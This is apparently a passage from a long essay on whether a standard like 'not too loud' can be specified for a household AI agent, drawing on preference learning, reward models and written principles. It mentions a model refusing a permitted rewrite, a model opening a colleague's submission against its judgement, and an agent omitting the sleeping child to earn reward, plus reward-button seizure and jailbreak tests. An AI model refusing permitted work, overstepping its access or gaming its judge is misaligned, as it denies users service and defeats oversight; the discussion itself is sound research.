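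*A Review of Machine Learning Approaches for the Personalization of Amplification* (Tasnim, Ni and colleagues, 2024) describes two laboratory studies that used inverse reinforcement learning, each with ten participants. In both, participants significantly preferred the learned settings to the standard ones and understood words in noise just as well with them. According to the review, though, settings learned in a laboratory may not work well outside it. Lelic, Marmel and Balling (2026) are more optimistic in their title, *Sound Preference Predicts Real-Life Hearing Aid Preference*, but they work in the hearing aid industry and the conference did not review their manuscript.

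### Whether preferences hold across situations

A learned setting stays useful only if the wearer keeps preferring it. *Consistency of Hearing Aid Setting Preference in Simulated Real-World Environments* (Walravens, Keidser and Hickson, 2020) points out that training a hearing aid requires people to prefer similar settings in similar environments. Two of the ten people who tried an early version of the Widex feature never reached a stable result, apparently because their preferences weren't systematic.

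Other research suggests that many wearers are fairly consistent. *Investigating the Provision and Context of Use of Hearing Aid Listening Programs* (2022) summarises three small or older studies. In one, 11 experienced users chose the same programme again in the same situation more often than chance, under almost all conditions. In another, 5 of 27 users preferred a different balance of frequencies in different conditions. The third found that users tended to keep the same balance of frequencies across simulated environments but sometimes changed the overall amplification. If that pattern is general, people's taste in tone carries over to new situations better than their taste in volume, which would make the household agent's task harder because it has to judge volume.

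Widex's records show more variation. The settings in a sample of 20,000 saved programmes cover the whole possible range, with some concentration at the limits. When Balling and colleagues grouped people's comparisons by activity, all the predicted settings for transport followed one pattern, which turned everything down. For "quiet", one common pattern turned everything down and another turned the bass and treble up, perhaps because some people want silence and others want to hear what is going on around them. The predictions come from a model fitted to many people's answers at once, so the patterns may partly reflect the model's uncertainty. Widex now uses these patterns to suggest two settings for whatever activity the wearer selects. The paper leaves open how far a setting learned for one situation suits another.

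Learning each situation separately would take many comparisons. Jensen's participants made 240 comparisons to cover 12 scenes, or 20 per scene. At that rate, learning the 256 household situations that eight yes-or-no facts can describe would take 5,120 comparisons, or about 14 hours at ten seconds each. Even 240 comparisons are a burden. *Preferred Strength of Noise Reduction for Normally Hearing and Hearing-Impaired Listeners* (2023) notes that audiologists rarely use paired comparisons because they take too long. A machine can avoid learning each situation separately only if the judgement is regular enough for answers in one situation to help predict answers in another, and a short list of rules requires the same regularity.

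### Wants and mistakes

Suppose a resident turns the music up to 75 dB(A) every Saturday. The resident might like that volume and set the knob to get it, which is the natural explanation. The resident might also not care about the volume and turn the knob from habit, or hate loud music but always turn the knob the wrong way when trying to lower it. All three explanations predict exactly the same behaviour, so watching the resident for longer won't show which is right.

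Armstrong and Mindermann make this precise. They split a person into a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and blunders. The behaviour *π* is then:

*π* = *p*(*R*)

An observer sees only the person's behaviour, *π*. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that maps the reward function to the behaviour, because one can define a planner that produces *π* regardless of what the person wants. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. An earlier theorem then implies that, however the machine acts, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

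Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when many theories fit the same data, doesn't help to work out what a person wants from their behaviour. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program). Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. A program that stores the behaviour and adds "whatever this person does is worth 1 point" is barely longer than the behaviour itself. A sensible explanation also has to distinguish the person's successes from their mistakes, which takes more code. Adding a minus sign in two places turns any sensible explanation into another of about the same length, in which the person wants the exact opposite and always fails to get it.

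This part of the argument isn't a complete proof, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call two of their results semi-formal and admit that someone could design a strange language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. They argue that their results would hold in any reasonable language.

Kripke's sceptic made a similar point about "plus" and "quus". In ordinary life people work out what others want well enough, because they don't rely on behaviour alone. They assume that a sober adult who can hear the speakers usually moves the knob in the direction that adult wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a belief a normative assumption, and say that a machine needs some too. They point out that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so people must already share many of these assumptions. The Bradley-Terry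 model also contains a normative assumption, that errors are random and become rarer as the difference between two options grows.

Systematic errors are a more realistic problem for a household than the theorem's strangest explanations. If people tend to pick the louder of two ten-second clips and then find that volume tiring over a whole evening, the Bradley-Terry model will treat the mistake as a preference, and more comparisons will only make the wrong estimate more certain. The resident could complain afterwards, but the complaint is also behaviour, and the agent has to assume that it is sincere.

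Tasnim and colleagues report that new hearing aid wearers often prefer less amplification than would be best for them, and that their tolerance changes as they get used to it. A device that learned only from their early choices would provide too little amplification. Those choices could be mistakes or real preferences that later change, and they are consistent with either explanation. An audiologist who encourages new wearers to persevere assumes that their later judgement is better. That assumption is probably right, but it doesn't come from their early choices.

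### Raters at a party and beside a sleeping child

People can also choose perfectly and still mislead the machine if their choices depend on something missing from its data. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this hidden context. It may be the day of the week, the rater's identity or the rater's purpose in judging.

Suppose an engineer asks many people whether music is better at 70 dB(A) or 50, and records only their answers. Of these people, 60% are at a party and gain 1 unit of benefit from 70 over 50. The other 40% are beside a sleeping child and lose 5 units. Everyone answers correctly for their own situation, so 70 wins 60% of the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model then gives:

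*u*(70) − *u*(50) = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41

The average effect of choosing 70 over 50 is:

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4

The fitted model ranks 70 above 50, but on average people would be better off with 50. This happens because comparisons record which option people prefer but not by how much. A million more answers wouldn't correct the error, and neither would a worse outcome for the child, because a loss of 500 units produces the same answer as a loss of 5.

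With more than two options, the result also depends on what the other options are. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if people compare every pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their average share of wins against the others, a rule known in voting theory as the Borda count. For example, a third option could be opera at 60 dB(A), which the party guests like least and the parents rank below the original music at 50 but above the original music at 70.

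| Option | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Music at 70 | 60% and 60% | 60% |
| Music at 50 | 40% and 100% | 70% |
| Opera at 60 | 40% and 0% | 20% |

Music at 50 now comes first, though nobody has changed their mind about 50 and 70. This better result is an accident of including an option that nobody wanted most. The guests can also reverse it by falsely claiming to prefer opera to music at 50. Music at 50 then wins only 40% of its comparisons against each rival, and 70 comes first again. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters who want to influence a model have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

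If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, the model still provably ranks the options correctly by average benefit. Loudness doesn't meet that condition, because a sleeping child counts against 70 dB(A) much more than against 50. There is also a proof that no method can recover average benefit from comparisons alone in every case. Average benefit isn't obviously the right goal anyway, since it gives great influence to whoever feels most strongly.

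### Recording the context, or allowing for it

The engineer in this example could record whether each person was at a party or beside a child. The model would then learn to play 70 at the party and 50 beside the child. Compared with playing 50 everywhere, this gains 0.6 units per occasion on average, while playing 70 everywhere loses 1.4. The household agent doesn't need to compromise between the two situations because it is never in both at once, except when the party is downstairs from the child.

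In a laboratory study described by Tasnim and colleagues, twenty people with hearing loss compared two hearing-aid settings. They had no overall preference, but they preferred one setting for understanding speech and the other for comfort. They also preferred the first for soft speech and the second for cafeteria noise. A model without the purpose or the sound as an input would have predicted no preference between the settings.

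Recording context works only if somebody knows what to record, which proved difficult in the FAA's survey. Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a method that doesn't require knowing this in advance. Their model learns a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that the score depends on a hidden fact. In a simulation where a hidden fact affected only the top fifth of the options, the model produced wide ranges only for those options.

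They then tried it on a collection of paired chatbot answers. Half the comparisons were about which answer was more helpful and half about which was less harmful, but the reward model's input didn't show which kind each comparison was. The researchers tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. They also counted how often its scores matched people's judgements of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

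| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, used cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Probabilities for a set of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Probabilities for a set of scores, used cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using a model cautiously means judging each answer by a score near the bottom of its range. The improvement came from this caution, since learning a range without it made the results slightly worse. A model trained only on the harmlessness half scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, but did no better than chance at judging helpfulness. These 2023 figures describe the scores of reward models, not the behaviour of finished chatbots.

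In the living room, a cautious agent that learned 70 dB(A) is sometimes 5 units worse than 50 would play at 50 every time, even at parties, where that is too quiet. From the range, the agent can tell that the situation matters but not which situation it is in. It would do better if it could tell when the child was asleep.

The engineer could also build a separate model for each rater, as the Widex app does for each wearer. Each model needs many answers from its rater, but other people's answers can supply a starting point. Tasnim and colleagues describe a study that took this approach with 576 paired comparisons of hearing-aid sound and predicted a new participant's preferences better than two rival methods did. Individual models suit hearing aids particularly well because only the wearer hears the sound. Speakers in a living room reach everybody, so even with perfect models of the dancers,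 the child and the neighbour, the agent would still have to decide how much weight to give each of them.

### A specification that nobody wrote

Once training stops, a model determines an output for every input, so it counts as a specification. The Widex app produces a small one consisting of three numbers, for bass, middle and treble, which most wearers could not have named beforehand. A neural network that judges whether music is too loud might contain billions of numbers, but it would also be a specification. If it matched human judgement, it would be the finite description that reading A rules out.

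The effect on reading B is less straightforward. Reading B is the claim that nobody can write the description in advance, and a defender could reply that nobody wrote the one a trained model uses. Reading B would then still be literally true, but it would lose most of its importance. It mattered because it seemed to show that a machine couldn't have a good specification before it met new cases. If a trained model judges new cases well, then it could have one, and people's failure to write it down would show only a limit on what people can write.

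The evidence is mixed on how well trained models judge new cases. Learned settings improved music for most of Jensen's participants but made no significant difference for speech. The reward models' helpfulness judgements matched people's in only about two thirds of comparisons, though some of the mismatch comes from raters disagreeing with each other. These results weaken reading B without refuting it.

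People also decided parts of these specifications in advance. Widex's engineers decided that the app would adjust three frequency bands, and how far it could adjust them. In all 12 of Jensen's scenes, some participants reached those limits, and the researchers think they would probably have gone further. More comparisons cannot find a setting that the engineers left out. Somebody also has to choose what question to ask, which facts to record and what to assume about errors. These choices are far fewer than the rules they replace, but they still require foresight.

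Another drawback of a learned specification is that it is hard to inspect. A bar owner in Virginia Beach can read a by-law and check a meter, but can't find out what a network will forbid by looking through its billions of numbers. Even three numbers may be hard to interpret. Jensen and colleagues looked for a connection between the adjustments people made and the benefit they got. Only one of 36 correlations was significant, so they concluded that the best setting for an individual is very hard to predict.

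None of this answers reading C, the claim that no fixed description stays right. A model trained in January and then frozen will keep applying January's standard. A new wearer who comes to tolerate more amplification will find the old settings too quiet. A family that comes to dislike music at dinner will find the household agent still following its old preference, which may even have changed because of what the agent played. Widex lets its suggestions change as users' preferences shift, and wearers can always run the comparisons again. Each new run produces a new specification, but a defender of reading C would question how long it will stay right.

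## Do language models and written principles settle the matter?

A chatbot asked whether music at 75 dB(A) is too loud beside a sleeping child will normally give a sensible answer. It can also usually tell a party from a bedtime, and a smoke alarm from either, though nobody gave it rules for these cases. It learned some version of the standard from a vast amount of human writing. A household could connect its speakers to such a model and pass on the resident's instruction word for word. This is a more serious reply to the claim about specification than a longer list of rules, because it seems to remove the need to write the standard down, which is supposed to be impossible.

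### What a good judge of outcomes would solve

Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, made a general argument of this kind in 2023. He considered a function that takes a description of a situation and returns a number for how good it is, and that people can inspect and rely on in practice. Engineers would then only have to make a machine aim for the function's output, instead of something as complicated as human values. The output is easy to point to, however complicated the function is. Barnett thought that language models such as GPT-4 had brought such a function much closer, and that this undercut older warnings about how hard it is to specify what people want.

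In a 2024 preface to his essay, Yudkowsky insisted that the essay was never about whether an AI could *understand* human values. Barnett replied that he had never accused anyone of predicting that AI would fail to understand them. He was disputing the claim that describing good outcomes takes an enormous amount of work.

Yudkowsky answered that even if engineers had a perfect black box for scoring outcomes, they would have no known way to make an AI pursue the outcomes the box scores highly. The box also has to take physical form. If it is a person pressing a button, a capable machine that experiments will discover that it can also get a high score by drugging the person or building a robot to seize the button. Barnett was more optimistic, because judging a result tends to be easier than producing it, and people can use other software to help monitor the machine.

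One argument on Yudkowsky's side treats training as something like a random draw from all possible goals. If it takes *N* bits to describe what people want, there are 2^*N* descriptions of that length, and a random draw will almost never find the right one. But this doesn't depend much on human values being complex. Even if *N* is only 100, about the information in a dozen typed characters, the chance is less than one in 10³⁰, so a random draw would miss a simple goal too. Engineers do get networks to compute very complicated functions, so the dispute is over whether such a function ends up controlling what the machine does.

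In the living room, an engineer might have a language model read the microphone's log and a short description of the scene, then reward the agent whenever the model judges the volume acceptable. If the agent also writes the description, it can earn the reward by leaving out the child. The agent is again optimising a proxy, though a much better one. A machine that judges well may also still act badly, as Claude Opus 5 did when it opened a colleague's submission against its own judgement.

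Barnett's argument about specification is the stronger one, at least for ordinary cases. Yudkowsky's main objection is about getting from having a standard to acting on it, so someone could accept all of it and still agree that reading B (nobody can write the description in advance) is now much weaker. But Barnett imagines a function that is both inspectable and reliable. A language model is as hard to inspect as any other trained network, so the evidence that it is reliable has to come from tests.

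### Predicting what people find appropriate

The most impressive test is *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025). It used ratings of 37 behaviours, including noisy ones like shouting, singing, whistling and talking on the phone, in 15 situations such as a bus, a church and a football game. In January 2023, 555 Americans had each rated 50 of the 555 combinations from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked four language models to estimate the average rating for every combination, and compared each model's error with how far each person's ratings were from the average.

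| Model | Average error, in points | People who were further from the average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

Rounding the models' estimates to whole numbers, the only ratings participants could give, hardly changes this. The comparison still favours the models because they had to predict the average, while the participants gave their own opinions, and someone who thinks singing on a bus is fine hasn't made a mistake. Strimling and colleagues reply that people rating appropriateness are largely reporting what they take the shared norm to be. That is partly true, but the participants would probably have done better if they had been asked to guess the average.

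Even with that discount, the result counts against reading B. Nobody listed the 555 verdicts for these models or wrote rules for combining behaviours with places, yet the models' estimates explained between 82% and 91% of the variation in the average ratings. The average rating is close to what an authority needs when it sets one standard for many people, but it is less useful to a household, which has its own tastes.

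All four models erred on mumbling at the movies, rating it between about 1 and 2, while people gave it an average of 4.00. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the models reflected mumbling's generally bad reputation and missed that it is the considerate way to speak in a cinema. If they are right, the models misjudged loudness because they overlooked the situation. The models also tended to err in the same direction as one another, with correlations between their errors of 0.29 to 0.60.

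A model can rank cases well and still put a limit in the wrong place. GPT-5 tracked the ups and downs of the human ratings slightly better than GPT-4.5 did, but its estimates were further from the ratings themselves. A household agent needs accurate estimates because it has to choose a volume.

### "Strong", "unlikely" and "slightly"

Research on vague words shows a similar pattern. In an early experiment, Lipkin, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners*, described a tug-of-war game in which players' strength averages 50 with a standard deviation of 20. They compared the strength thresholds that a model and 60 people set for sentences such as "Jack is strong". The model, a now obsolete OpenAI system, matched people well on "strong", "very strong" and even "very strong for a beginner". It matched them on only half of the sentences with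 a negation, and it consistently set the threshold for "weak" too high. A household agent with the same faults might understand "loud" but misjudge "not too loud" and "quiet".

Newer models match the order of people's judgements better than their size. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compared several models' readings of probability words with a benchmark that combines 20 studies of people. The models put the words in the right order but overall assigned them higher probabilities than people do. Their readings were most erratic for "possible", which people also find hard to express as a number. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), people and a model rated someone's ability after a sentence with "even" or "only". ("Even Tom solved it" suggests that Tom isn't very good.) Both gave lower ratings after "even", but the model's ratings were further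 apart, averaging 1.41 after "even" and 5.00 after "only", compared with 2.07 and 4.31 for people.

*Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) comes closest to a volume control, because a model had to turn words such as "slightly" and "somewhat" into numerical actions. The model, a version of Claude Haiku, gave these words numbers that were close together, and the situation affected the numbers more than the word did. This may be an accurate picture of English, since few people could say how many decibels separate "slightly" from "somewhat". It may also be a fault in the model, because the experiment had no human participants for comparison.

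Text also leaves out how people say things. A resident may say "it's fine" in a tone that shows it isn't. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026), ten people listened to 100 clips in which only the speaker's tone could reveal frustration, and were right 65% of the time. Models that take speech as input scored 15 to 17 points lower, which is about chance. Frustrated *wording* moved the models' judgements by 42 to 60 points, against 13 for people. People weren't very good at this either, but an agent that responds only to complaints put into words will miss some frustration that a person would hear.

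Human use of such words can be regular enough for a short formula, which helps to explain why a machine can learn it. Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues (2025), in *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials*, worked with 16,800 human ratings of whether words such as "just" and "recently" suit an event that happened a time *t* ago. Their formula is:

fit = exp(−½ × ((Φ(*t*/*σ*) − *μ*) / *s*)²)

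*σ* depends on the event, and *μ* and *s* depend on the word. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which here rises from 0.5 towards 1 as time passes, faster when *σ* is small. *σ* is about 16 hours for brushing one's teeth and about seven months for a birthday. For "just", *μ* is 0.48 and *s* is 0.04. A day after the event, the formula gives "I just had my birthday" a fit of 0.86 and "I just brushed my teeth" a fit of almost zero.

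This scheme needs 14 numbers to cover six events and four words. Fitting every pair separately takes 48 and predicts about equally well. So the meaning of "just" varies greatly with the event while the rule behind it stays the same, much like the rule for "too" with its open parameter. However, Kenneweg and colleagues fitted the formula to ratings they already had, and six events is a small sample of what people do.

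### How written principles enter training

AI companies don't rely on whatever standard a model has absorbed from its reading. They also write down how they want it to behave, and use the text in training. Anthropic's method, constitutional AI, starts with a list of principles in ordinary language. As He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe it, the training has two phases:

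1. A model trained only to be helpful answers requests that may be harmful. A copy of the model criticises each answer in the light of one principle picked at random, and the first model rewrites its answer. After several rounds, the company trains a new model on the rewritten answers.
2. The new model produces pairs of answers. A model acting as judge picks the one that better fits a randomly chosen principle, and these choices become the reward for reinforcement learning.

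The principles affect the new model only indirectly. A model applies them to particular cases, first as critic and then as judge, and the new model is trained on the results. If the judge takes "minimise harm" to include hurt feelings in one case but only physical injury in the next, the reward will reflect both interpretations.

The early principles were short instructions for comparing answers, such as to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person would more likely say". Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 is much longer. It generally favours good judgement over strict rules and explains its reasons, but it keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as on helping anyone build biological weapons. OpenAI's Model Spec also combines rules with judgement. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) examined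 the 2025 version, which restricts some content in a section called "Stay in bounds". That version also tells the model to "assume best intentions" and lets it push back politely, as a conscientious employee would, against requests that harm the user's own interests.

These choices resemble those of noise-law drafters, who use rules for the worst cases and standards for the rest. The standards use words that can be uncertain in two ways, which *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes as ambiguity and vagueness. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm. It is also vague because, even once everyone agrees to discuss emotional harm, it may be unclear whether a particular remark causes any.

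### Whether the principles decide the case

He and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift under Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm. An earlier passenger had mentioned a deadly epidemic and an order to stay indoors, and now a couple wanted to go down to the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside. It later let them out, reasoning that further confinement would do more harm than good, but the laws required neither decision.

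*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) sorts such choices between two answers into three kinds. There is consensus if all the relevant principles favour the same answer, conflict if two of them favour different answers, and indifference if none favours either. In cases of conflict or indifference, the annotator, who may be a person or a model, has to use discretion. For a household with the principles "let guests enjoy themselves" and "protect people's sleep", the choice between 70 dB(A) and 50 dB(A) is a conflict when there is a party while a child is asleep. The choice between two songs that the guests like equally, played at the same volume, is a case of indifference.

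Adding principles reduces indifference but can create conflict. To illustrate how strong this effect can be, suppose each principle favours neither answer in 80% of pairs, the first in 10% and the second in 10%, independently of the others.

| Number of principles | Indifference | Consensus | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 43% | 5% |
| 10 | 11% | 48% | 41% |
| 30 | under 1% | 8% | 92% |

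Real principles overlap, so conflict should grow more slowly than this. Buyl and colleagues also point out that dropping a controversial principle, or making one more specific, removes conflicts but may simply bring the indifference back.

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) reports that Buyl and colleagues examined data used to train models on preferences and found that, in a large part of it, the principles conflict or don't favour any response. They also found that annotators disagreed in cases where the principles all favoured the same response. That disagreement is harder to attribute to the principles, and some of it may be due to carelessness.

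To find conflicts between values, Zhang and colleagues took random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in use, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and had models write requests that force a choice between the two. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 by how far it favoured each value, and the researchers used the spread of the scores to measure disagreement. Of more than 300,000 requests, over 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

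We can learn little about any one document from that figure, because the four companies don't train their models on the same one. The more useful test compared five OpenAI models' answers with OpenAI's own Model Spec. Three models from different companies judged whether each answer complied, and the majority verdict counted.

| Requests (1,000 of each kind) | All five answers pass | All five answers fail |
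|---|---|---|
| Picked at random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| Strong disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| Strong disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the right-hand column. When all five models fail, the text may be at fault, because every available answer breaks some part of it. In one kind of request, for instance, giving risky information breaks the safety rules and refusing it breaks "assume best intentions". But the table can also be read more favourably. All the requests were meant to set values against each other, yet even in the worst group, at least one of the five answers satisfied the judges for about 95% of requests, so outright contradictions seem uncommon.

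More often, the text permits too much. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the OpenAI models declined to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some suggested other ways to stay safe, while others just refused. The judges decided that all of these responses complied with the Model Spec, so it gave no reason to prefer the more helpful refusals. Similarly, a rule that music in the living room must not wake the child permits both quiet music and silence.

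The judges also disagreed with one another. Claude Sonnet 4 found fault with 48% of 5,000 answers, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fault with about 36%. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.42 (kappa). In one case, an OpenAI model declined to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang and emojis. Gemini approved of the refusal, citing the passage about the conscientious employee. Claude objected, citing a passage that lets the model transform text supplied by the user. Both passages are in the document, and neither judge had misread it. This is good evidence for reading D, that even when a text is right, people can't tell from it alone how to apply it. The evidence would be stronger with human judges, since all three were language models from 2025.

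A different panel had trouble agreeing on simpler texts. He and colleagues turned Anthropic's 2023 constitution into 56 separate rules and asked five open models whether answers in real conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. Modest individual disagreement can produce rates near that level. If each model independently departs from the usual verdict 13% of the time, at least one of five will do so in about half of all cases. But two rules split the panel in over 85% of conversations, which by the same reasoning requires a roughly two-to-one division of opinion.

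One of those two rules requires an answer to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which is hard to judge when the answer is a soup recipe. Constitutional AI has no separate step for deciding whether a principle is relevant, so part of the disagreement may come from applying a rule to conversations it was never meant for.

### Where the judgement goes

Razeghi draws the general conclusion from findings like these that a principle can be perfectly clear and still leave open which facts of the case matter, how broadly to read it, and how to weigh it against other principles. Somebody or something must settle these points to reach a verdict. The argument comes from hermeneutics, the study of interpretation, which holds that people work out what a general text demands partly by applying it to particular cases.

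No text, not even a recipe, fully determines its own application, because any rule for applying it would need a further rule. As a criticism of alignment in particular, "principles rarely determine their own application" looks too strong, given that for 76% of difficult requests, all five OpenAI models passed. Principles seem to settle many cases well enough for readers with similar training, and to leave a minority open.

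Razeghi is more persuasive about what happens after the judgement is made. Preference data usually record only which answer the annotator chose. If a log shows a preference for 50 dB(A) over 70, nobody can tell whether the annotator put the child's sleep before the party, disliked the song, or followed the company's instruction to break ties in favour of quiet. Yet the company can describe the model as trained on its published principles, which Buyl and colleagues call "alignment-washing".

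Checking the model against a fixed set of recorded answers may not expose the problem, because in use the model generates its own answers, which may include asking a question, refusing, or playing the music at 62. Razeghi gives a bound on the possible error. If every answer is assigned a loss between 0 and 1, the average loss in use differs from the average loss in the audit by at most the total variation distance, a measure of how far apart the two distributions of answers are. Suppose 30% of what the agent does in use is of a kind that never appears in the audit, and the rest matches the audit exactly. The distance is then 0.3, so if the audit finds an average loss of 0.02, the actual average could be as high as 0.32. The bound doesn't show that the loss is that high, and as Razeghi says, it isn't a model of interpretation. But it is a reason to test the agent on its own behaviour, over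 whole conversations in which one decision affects the next.

### Canons, clearer wording and precedent

Courts have long faced this problem, and He and colleagues tried two of their remedies. The first is to tell the judge how to interpret a rule. They wrote 12 interpretive strategies, two of them general (stick to the narrow wording, or follow the broad purpose) and ten adapted from the canons that American judges use to read statutes. A house rule against loud music after ten applies to a film under the broad strategy but not under the narrow one. When given no strategy, all five models tended towards broad readings, though this varied from rule to rule.

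For the five most disputed rules, the panel of five models generally disagreed most, or nearly so, when it had no strategy to follow. Giving every model the same strategy usually reduced disagreement, but for the rule about humanity's benefit, only a few of the 12 strategies did. So somebody also has to decide which strategy is right for each rule.

The second remedy is to rewrite the rule. He and colleagues had a small model propose new wordings. A judge then read each wording using each of the 12 strategies in turn, and the researchers kept the wordings on which its readings agreed. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all 12 readings agree and 1 when they split evenly.

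| Original rule: "Your response must..." | Revised rule: "Your response must..." | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, family and property rights | not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | not contain content that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
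| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

(The table shortens the rules.) Entropy would be 0.413 if one of the 12 readings differed from the others in every conversation, and 0.033 if that happened in about one conversation in 13. These are large gains from small edits, and they held up on 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting. But they come from one judge model reading in 12 ways, so they don't establish that different models, or people, would agree as closely.

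The first three revisions each replace a duty to do something with a duty not to do something. Readers can disagree about whether a soup recipe meets the original rule to oppose torture, but it plainly meets the revised rule not to promote it. Readers agree more about the revised rule partly because it requires less. Most of the seven people who compared the old and new wordings saw no substantial change of meaning. That is surprising for the torture rule, and He and colleagues themselves describe its two versions as requiring different things. (Their discussion gives the two wordings in the opposite order from their list of rules, but this doesn't affect the difference.) Similarly, a household could make "don't disturb anyone" much easier to apply by changing it to "don't play anything with the intention of disturbing anyone", but the neighbour would be no better off.

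Precedent relies on past cases instead of the wording of a rule. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2025) argues that judges and language models face the same task of extending patterns from past decisions to new situations. In law, each decision adds detail to the rule and limits what later judges can do with it. Alignment researchers have begun to build similar collections of decided cases for models. The household's collection might include rulings that piano practice at 60 dB(A) was acceptable during a nap and that drum practice at the same level was not.

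This suits a tacit standard because the residents only have to decide cases, which they are good at, without explaining their decisions. It also records the judgements that Razeghi wants to make visible, particularly if each decision comes with a reason. But if somebody then takes up the violin, the piano case supports opposite decisions depending on whether what matters is the child's familiarity with the instrument or the fact that it has a melody. Caputo acknowledges that several extensions can fit the precedents equally well, and that judges then turn to justice, policy or principle to choose between them. So precedent narrows the gap in the same places as Hart's clear cases did, and hard cases still depend on values.

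Precedent can also preserve mistakes, because it is meant to make judges sometimes follow decisions they disagree with. The family that came to dislike music at dinner would want to overrule its earlier decision, and a collection of cases stays right only if the household is willing to do that.

### Agreement and correctness

All these remedies aim at consistency, which is valuable. An agent that treats like cases alike can give a better answer to a guest who suspects it of bias against hip-hop. Virginia's judges struck down a noise law largely because nobody could predict how an officer would apply it, and He and colleagues suggest that AI companies could remove vague principles for the same reason. But consistency does not guarantee correctness, since readers can all agree on a wrong interpretation.

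Suppose the music is at 65 dB(A) on each of 100 evenings. On 40 of them there is a party and the level is fine, and on the other 60 it is too loud. If five models apply the rule "nothing above 50 dB(A)", they agree every time, so the entropy of their answers is zero, but they are right on only 60 evenings. If they instead apply the rule "not too loud for what people are doing", and each is right 85% of the time, independently of the others, at least one dissents on about 56 evenings, but the majority is right on about 97. Anyone who chose the rule with the lower entropy would pick the 50 dB(A) limit, even though it is right less often.

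The second result depends on the models making different mistakes, and real models often make the same ones. The four that Strimling and colleagues tested would have given very similar judgements of mumbling in a cinema. A panel of them would have produced a clear rule and a confident verdict, and only asking the audience would have revealed the disagreement.

He and colleagues accept that their method doesn't guarantee a match with what the rule's author intended. A household can check this fairly easily, because the residents can set aside a few dozen of their own verdicts and see which wording reproduces them. A company with a rule to "minimize overall threats to humanity" has no such list. It could ask the people who drafted the rule, but they may disagree, and they will not have formed a view on many cases.

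## How can a machine act when the standard stays open?

People can often judge a case when asked, even if they have never thought about it before. A guest who wants to play a record at midnight can ask the people upstairs whether it's too loud, without needing a theory of loudness. The parties to an incomplete contract settle many of its gaps the same way, as they reach them. The household agent could also ask, if it could tell when a question was worth the interruption.

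In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues gave this idea a mathematical form, now usually known as an assistance game. A person and a machine share a reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with a probability for each function the person might have, and treats the person's choices, corrections and statements as evidence. It learns while it acts, whereas in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning it watches first and acts later. It can therefore take time to ask a question if the answer is likely to improve what it does next. It also has a reason to let a resident switch the music off, because a resident who reaches for the switch probably finds the music too loud.

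### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the agent is about to play a record and puts the probability that the volume is acceptable at *p*. Playing gains 1 if it is acceptable and loses 4 if it is too loud. Silence is worth 0. Asking costs 0.3 for the interruption, after which the agent plays if the answer is yes and stays silent if it is no. The expected values are:

- playing: *p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 4
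- silence: 0
- asking: *p* − 0.3

The agent does best to stay silent if *p* is below 0.3, ask if *p* is between 0.3 and 0.925, and play if *p* is above 0.925. An agent that couldn't ask would do best to play whenever *p* was above 0.8. At exactly 0.8, playing and silence are both worth 0, while asking is worth 0.5.

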